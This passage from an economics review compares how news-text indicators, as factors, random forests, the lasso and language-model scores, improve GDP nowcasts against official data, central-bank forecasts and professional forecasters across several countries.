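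Tone is also a poor measure of how deep a recession is. The Swiss factor fell about as far in 2020 as in the financial crisis, although GDP fell much further in 2020. Once nearly every article is gloomy, average tone can hardly fall further. A linear bridge equation will therefore underestimate an unusually deep slump, even when it correctly signals the start.

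## What text adds to other economic data, and how factors compare with other methods

An autoregression is an easy benchmark to beat because it ignores the jobs figures, stock prices and business surveys that most forecasters already have. Burri's news factor clearly beat it but was slightly less accurate than a single composite indicator, the KOF Economic Barometer.

A researcher can compare text with other data by fitting a separate model to each and seeing which has smaller errors. Testing whether text adds anything requires putting both in one model or combining their forecasts. Text can improve a forecast even if it predicts less accurately on its own. For example, if a text model's errors are 10% larger than those of a model with official data, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average of the two forecasts has errors about 3% smaller than those of the official-data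 model.

### News topics against more than 100 US indicators

Ellingsen and colleagues compared their 80 topic shares with the FRED-MD indicators as predictors of US GDP, consumption and business investment from the first quarter of 1996 to the first quarter of 2020. At the end of each month of a quarter, they forecast growth in that quarter and the next two, giving nine cases for each target.

Their equations were unrestricted MIDAS regressions with up to six monthly lags of each predictor. The 80 topics alone would require roughly 500 coefficients, so they tried three methods that work with many predictors: the lasso, a regression on three principal components, and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The table shows the RMSE of the best news model and the best FRED-MD model in each case, relative to an autoregression.

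| Quarter forecast | Month of the forecast | Consumption: news | Consumption: FRED-MD | Investment: news | Investment: FRED-MD | GDP: news | GDP: FRED-MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 1 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| | 2 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| | 3 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Next | 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
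| | 2 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| | 3 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Two ahead | 1 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| | 2 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| | 3 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

For consumption, forecasts from news were more accurate than forecasts from FRED-MD in seven of the nine cases, and most of the differences were significant at the 10% level. For investment, forecasts from FRED-MD were more accurate in all nine. For GDP, neither dataset was significantly better.

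FRED-MD gave more accurate consumption forecasts than news only when forecasting the current quarter in its second or third month. By then, FRED-MD includes official consumption figures for part of the quarter. News-based forecasts lack this advantage, and those for the current quarter hardly improved from month to month. For the next quarter, their errors were 4% to 8% smaller than those of forecasts based on FRED-MD.

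Ellingsen and colleagues suggest that households form their expectations partly from the news, whereas the professionals who decide on investment have other sources. The most useful predictors fit this explanation. When they gave a random forest both the news data and FRED-MD, news about personal finance, the bond market, negotiations and health care ranked among the ten most important predictors of consumption. The ten most important predictors of investment all came from FRED-MD, and seven were labour-market series.

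Two features of the test may have favoured news. Ellingsen and colleagues filled in missing readings with each series' average, which does little harm to a topic with low autocorrelation but a lot to a persistent series such as housing starts. Their version of FRED-MD also has only one survey, of consumer sentiment, and no purchasing managers' index. Business surveys are the closest substitute for news because they are also available early.

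Picking the best of three methods after seeing the results also makes both datasets look better than they would have in practice. Ellingsen and colleagues therefore combined all six forecasts, with weights based only on past errors, and tested the result from 2002 onwards. In forecasts made in the first month of a quarter, the news models received more than 70% of the weight for consumption and more than 50% for GDP during most of that period. For investment, they received more than 20% at the two longer horizons. Combining the forecasts worked slightly better than merging the two datasets into one panel, which supports keeping text factors and official-data factors separate.

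Professional forecasters were more accurate than the news models in every case. The best news model's errors were larger than those of the average forecast in the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's quarterly survey, by 9% to 20% for consumption, 13% to 39% for GDP and 38% to 54% for investment. For consumption, most of the gap in the current-quarter forecasts came from the Great Recession, when the professionals could adjust their forecasts to events without precedent in the models' data.

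### Why random forests beat factors with these topics

The random forest was the best news model in 85% of cases, or about 23 of 27, but in fewer than half of the cases with FRED-MD. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of past quarters, with some quarters appearing more than once.
2. Take a random third of the predictors. Find the one predictor and the threshold that best separate quarters of high growth from quarters of low growth.
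3. Split each group again in the same way, and continue until the groups are small. The result is one tree.
4. To make a forecast, find the group that matches the latest readings and take its average growth.
5. Repeat all this 500 times and average the forecasts.

Thresholds suit topic shares because many topics barely move for years and then spike. A tree can leave the forecast unchanged during ordinary variation in the share of news about the bond market, and change it only when that share passes, say, twice its usual level. A linear regression applies the same coefficient to small and large movements.

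The useful topics also changed often. A lasso regression on both datasets selected only about 5% of the news predictors on average. A news predictor of consumption had roughly a 1% chance of staying selected for 15 quarters in a row, while a FRED-MD predictor's chance was more than three times as high. Official series are usually more closely related to one another than topics are, so the lasso's tendency to switch between predictors that move together can't easily explain this difference.

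Factors average many series with fairly stable weights, so they work poorly when only a few indicators have predictive power and only for a short time. If only four of 80 unrelated indicators matter for consumption, the average of all 80 has a squared correlation of 5% with the average of those four. If a different four matter two years later, even targeted factors, which use indicators chosen from past data, will be out of date.

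Topic shares are also unusually ill-suited to principal components, because they add up to one and so have little common movement for a factor to capture. Multiplying them by tone helps, because the newspaper's overall tone then affects every series. Thorsrud used tone-adjusted topic shares in a factor model, as did van Dijk and de Winter.

The comparison also put factors at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to text. If the regression used all six lags of the three factors, it had 18 slope coefficients, and the first forecasts relied on only 44 quarters of data. Under the formula of Belkin and colleagues, this adds 72% to the error variance, whereas a bridge equation with the quarterly averages of the same three factors would add about 8%. The results are therefore good evidence for random forests with topic shares, but weaker evidence against a simple factor model.

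### Adding news to a factor model

To test what news adds to other data, Van Dijk and de Winter added their 64 tone-adjusted topics to a dynamic factor model of Dutch GDP and 58 monthly indicators. They made eight monthly forecasts for each quarter from mid-2003 to the third quarter of 2020. The table gives the RMSE of the model with news relative to the same model without it, using the second quarter as an example.

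| Forecast of second-quarter growth made on | Full sample | Without 2020 | Also without the first quarter of 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 1 February | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 1 March | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 1 April | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 1 May | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 1 June | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 1 July | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 1 August | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.85 |

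Their headline result is a reduction of up to 37% in mean squared error, which corresponds to the 0.79 in the last column, or a 21% smaller typical error. This result depends on leaving out both crises. Over the full sample, news barely changed the accuracy of forecasts made before or during the quarter and worsened those made after it.

Leaving out 2020 is easy to defend because three extreme quarters would otherwise determine the result. Dropping the first quarter of 2009 is more questionable. Dutch GDP fell by 3.7% in that quarter, and the model with news did much worse than the model without it when estimating growth after the quarter had ended. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that adding news raised the error of the 1 August-type forecast from about 2 percentage points to 2.7. The middle column is therefore the fairer summary, and it shows gains of 11% to 13%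 for estimates made during the quarter, all significant at the 5% level.

None of the 58 indicators is a business or consumer survey, so some of the gain may come from information that a survey would also provide. In France, however, Bortoli and colleagues found that adding news improved a model that already included a business survey.

The Dutch study also compared versions of the news data, again excluding the crisis quarters. Replacing topic shares with tone-adjusted topics reduced the squared error of the mid-quarter nowcast by 22%. Using 64 narrow topics instead of four broad ones reduced it by 13%. This suggests that a factor model can use detailed topics without the researcher merging them all first.

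Ellingsen and colleagues, by contrast, found that their consumption forecasts had errors 2% to 7% smaller with topic shares alone than with shares multiplied by tone. But their measure of tone was crude. For each topic and day, they scored only the article that best matched the topic, using a general psychological word list. The Dutch measure covered every article and used a word list made for financial news. Tone may also improve random forest forecasts less, because the method doesn't depend on the series moving together.

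The remaining tests point the same way, with different benchmarks:

- Kalamara and colleagues added text from three British newspapers to a factor model built from 33 series. The text improved forecasts of GDP, inflation and unemployment, especially in periods of stress. Their most successful approach gave counts of individual terms to machine-learning methods, without first reducing them to one index.
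- Barbaglia and colleagues found significant improvements for several US series when they added the tone of economic news to factors from macroeconomic data.
- Kwon and colleagues, at the Bank for International Settlements, concluded in 2025 that their language-model indices of growth and inflation news contain information that traditional data do not. However, they added them only to simple statistical models, which leaves more room for improvement than a large factor model does.

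### Can text improve a central bank's own nowcast?

Central banks combine many data sources with staff judgement, so their nowcasts are a much harder benchmark. *Nowcasting using news topics. Big Data versus big bank* (Thorsrud, 2016) compared a news model with two forecasts from Norges Bank, Norway's central bank. One was the official nowcast, which includes judgement. The other came from a system that combines hundreds of statistical models, none of which uses text.

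Thorsrud's model extracts one daily factor from 20 tone-adjusted topics and past GDP growth. It lets the loadings change over time and sets a loading to zero whenever it is below an estimated threshold. A topic can therefore drop out of the factor when it stops being useful and return later, which lets a factor model address short-lived predictors.

The table shows RMSEs in percentage points for Norwegian growth from 2004 to 2014. The news model and the autoregression have 40 forecasts each, while the Norges Bank forecasts are available for only 31 quarters.

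| GDP figure used as the outcome | News factor | Autoregression | Norges Bank, official | Norges Bank, combined models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Fifth release | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

In Thorsrud's study, a single factor from one newspaper was about as accurate as Norges Bank's whole forecasting system, with no significant differences between them. Thorsrud also reports gains of up to 15% over Norges Bank, but only if the test stops in 2011. The news model did better around the financial crisis and then lost that advantage. Thorsrud chose the 20 topics using results from an earlier study of the same newspaper, which probably introduced some hindsight.

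Thorsrud then tested whether news could have improved the official nowcast, by regressing actual growth on both forecasts:

$$\text{growth} = -0.04 + 0.59 \times \text{official nowcast} + 0.49 \times \text{news nowcast}$$

Both coefficients are significant. If the official nowcast is 0.5% and the news nowcast is 0.9%, the equation gives 0.7%, which is also their simple average. When the combined-model forecast is added, the news coefficient falls to 0.33 and is no longer significant, although any separate effect would be hard to detect with 31 observations and three closely related forecasts.

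De Bondt and Sun set themselves a similar test for the euro area, with much less text. Their source was the two-page press release that accompanies the monthly purchasing managers' index (PMI). They asked ChatGPT to rate the activity that each release described from −4 to +4, averaged the scores over the quarter and added them to an existing estimate:

$$\text{growth} = \text{existing estimate} + \beta \times \text{score}$$

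The existing estimate was either the nowcast in the staff projections of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks, or the first official GDP figure. With the staff nowcast, $\beta$ was 0.08 over the full sample, so an average score of 2 would raise the nowcast by 0.16 percentage points. Adding the PMI itself alongside the score did not improve the results further.

From 2016 to 2022, the scores reduced the out-of-sample RMSE by 8% to 9% relative to the staff nowcast and by 17% to 18% relative to the first GDP figure. They increased it in 2023 and 2024, when the benchmarks' errors were unusually small.

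The staff complete their nowcast when only two of the quarter's three press releases are available, and the coefficient was no longer significant in ordinary regressions that used only two months of scores. The scores may also reflect memorised outcomes, because GPT-4o produced them and its training data cover most of the test period.

### News can predict revisions

De Bondt and Sun's comparison with the first GDP figure raises another possibility, that text helps to predict how the statistical office will revise its estimate. Thorsrud found direct evidence of this in Norway. For a given first release, a news nowcast one percentage point higher was associated with an upward revision of 0.45 points between the first and fifth releases. The regression explained 23% of the variance of the revisions.

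First GDP estimates rely on extrapolation where data are missing. For the euro area's first figure, statisticians have two months of manufacturing output and one month of market services output. The PMI press releases already cover all three months of the quarter, and services make up 73% of the composite index.

Ellingsen and colleagues also found that news did relatively better when they scored forecasts against final GDP data rather than early releases. Text is therefore more useful for estimating the final figure than for predicting the first release, but the size of the benefit varies. The euro area's first estimate had a typical error of only about 0.05 percentage points from 2016 to 2019, so even an 18% improvement would reduce the error by less than 0.01 points.

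### Text adds most before the official data arrive

How much text improves a forecast depends on what other data are already available. Ashwin, Kalamara and Saiz (2024), in *Nowcasting Euro area GDP with news sentiment*, built daily indicators from 15 European newspapers and found that they helped most early in the quarter, before other indicators were available. The Dutch and US results show a similar pattern. In the full Dutch sample, news slightly improved the forecasts at first but made them worse once most of the quarter's official data had arrived. In the US consumption forecasts, news had a clear advantage in the first month but not in the second.

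The PMI scores differed in that only the full quarter's scores improved the existing estimates significantly. De Bondt and Sun relate this to a finding by Ashwin and colleagues that the PMI itself is most useful near the end of the quarter. Firms in the PMI survey report changes since the previous month, so each release adds a new measurement. Newspapers also comment on expected developments, and much of what they report in the third month is no longer new.

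Euro-area forecasters also have to handle news in several languages. Ashwin and colleagues machine-translated the articles into English. Saiz and Medina Magro (2025), in *What can newspaper articles reveal about the euro area economy?*, instead used dictionaries in German, French, Italian and Spanish. Avoiding translation makes the indicator easier to update and removes one more neural network that might contain information from after the forecast date. Adding up the four countries' indices gave a reliable indicator for the whole euro area in several nowcasting and forecasting tests.

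Country-level news can also help enlarge the sample. Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcasting and aggregation*, estimated MIDAS regressions for 19 euro-area countries as a panel, using official releases and daily news. The panel provides 19 GDP series instead of one. The countries share most of their recessions, so these series contain far less information than 19 independent ones would, but they can still help a method with many coefficients.

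### Forecasts of very bad outcomes

Text may matter more for the risk of a slump than for average growth. Adämmer and colleagues used news and FRED-MD to forecast the quantiles of US employment, output, inflation and consumer sentiment. News improved forecasts of tail risks beyond what FRED-MD provided, most of all when they combined the amount of coverage with its tone. Nonlinear methods did better overall than linear ones. Barbaglia and colleagues also found that news tone helps explain the tails of several US series.

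A linear factor model treats a fall in tone from 0 to −1 the same as a fall from −2 to −3, though the first might mean slightly slower growth and the second a banking crisis. The factor can still help forecast tail risk if the forecaster puts it into a quantile regression, which estimates a separate coefficient for each quantile. The 5% quantile can then respond more strongly to bad news than the median does.

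Nonlinear methods need examples of crises to learn from, and there are very few. Ashwin and colleagues found that such models could help capture extreme movements in euro-area growth, but only with enough training data. A random forest also cannot predict a deeper slump than the worst one in its training data, because its forecast is an average of past outcomes. A forest trained before 2020 could not have forecast the fall in GDP that spring, however bad the news was. A linear equation can extrapolate beyond past outcomes, though it may do so badly.

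The words a sentiment measure counts also matter in a crisis. Ashwin and colleagues found that general sentiment measures responded better to unexpected events than measures focused on economics. For example, a pandemic first appears in the news in words about illness and death, which a list of economic terms leaves out.

### Language models that produce the forecast themselves

All the methods so far turn text into numbers and then estimate a regression or a forest. A language model with web search can skip both steps and estimate the next figure directly from the text it finds. In the 2026 live test by Zhao and colleagues, such models were about as accurate as professional forecasters.

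That is a strong result, given that the news models of Ellingsen and colleagues had GDP errors 13% to 39% larger than the professionals'. But the two tests are not directly comparable, because the live test lasted six months and consisted mostly of monthly indicators, while the news models were tested on 97 quarters that included two recessions. The live test is too short to show how language models would perform at the start of a crisis.

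The live test also doesn't measure what text adds. A model with web search can find surveys, official data and published professional forecasts, so its accuracy may come from summarising them. If it mostly repeats the consensus, it will be about as accurate as the professionals, and averaging its estimate with theirs will help little. A regression of outcomes on both forecasts, like Thorsrud's, would test whether the model adds information beyond the professionals' forecasts, but it would need several years of live forecasts.

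For a central bank, the greater difficulty with a language model is explaining why its forecast changed. In a bridge equation, the nowcast changes by the change in the factor times a known coefficient. A language model can give a reason for its new estimate, but that may not be the actual cause of the change. The company that provides the model can also replace it, and the bank would then have to start a new record of its accuracy.

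### The evidence for and against factors

The main argument for factors is that they leave few coefficients to estimate. Other methods must use the same short history of GDP to determine which of hundreds of predictors matter. In the French study, a penalised regression on thousands of word frequencies did no better than a single index of tone.

Factors also change more slowly than a list of selected predictors. In the US study, the lasso rarely kept a topic for long, and the choice of method affected the accuracy of news forecasts more than that of FRED-MD forecasts. A forecaster who had picked the wrong method in 1996 would have lost much of the benefit of using news. Structural change can still affect a factor, but no single indicator can enter or leave it abruptly unless the model allows it, as Thorsrud's does.

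The third advantage is that people can read a factor as an index. Thorsrud's daily factor shows the state of the Norwegian economy without reference to a forecast. In the Dutch model, the weights show that news about financial markets and firms matters most, while political news matters little. A random forest can rank its predictors by importance, but the ranking doesn't show whether a topic raised or lowered this month's forecast.

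However, the random forest was more accurate with US topic shares, and its advantage did not come from a few crisis quarters. News already forecast consumption better than FRED-MD before the Great Recession. The British evidence also favours machine-learning methods that use individual terms, and the research on tail risk favours nonlinear methods. Because these studies cover different countries and targets, the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one dataset.

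Neural networks now have a small advantage with official data too. In the test by Carriero and colleagues, which did not include text, the network still forecast slightly better than the autoregression at longer horizons, but the factor model no longer did.

The table summarises how the methods differ for a forecaster with a text panel.

| Method | Best evidence in its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
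| Factors | Dutch GDP: errors 11% to 13% smaller during the quarter when news joined the model, without 2020 | Miss topics that matter briefly or only when they spike |
| Lasso | US consumption: the best current-quarter nowcasts late in the quarter, with FRED-MD | Selected topics rarely last |
| Random forest | US topic shares: best news model in 85% of cases | Cannot predict a slump deeper than any in its data |
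| Neural network | Official US data: more accurate than the autoregression at every horizon | Needs far more training data than GDP provides |
| Direct language-model nowcast | Comparable to professionals over six live months | No long test free of memorised outcomes |

Forecasters can also combine these methods. A random forest can use a few text factors as predictors instead of hundreds of topics, which removes much of the noise and still lets the forest model threshold effects. Another option is to average a factor model's forecast with a forest's, since a linear model and a forest tend to make different mistakes. In the US study, weights based on past errors reduced the error of the combined consumption forecast by 2% to 12% compared with equal weights, but made no difference for GDP.
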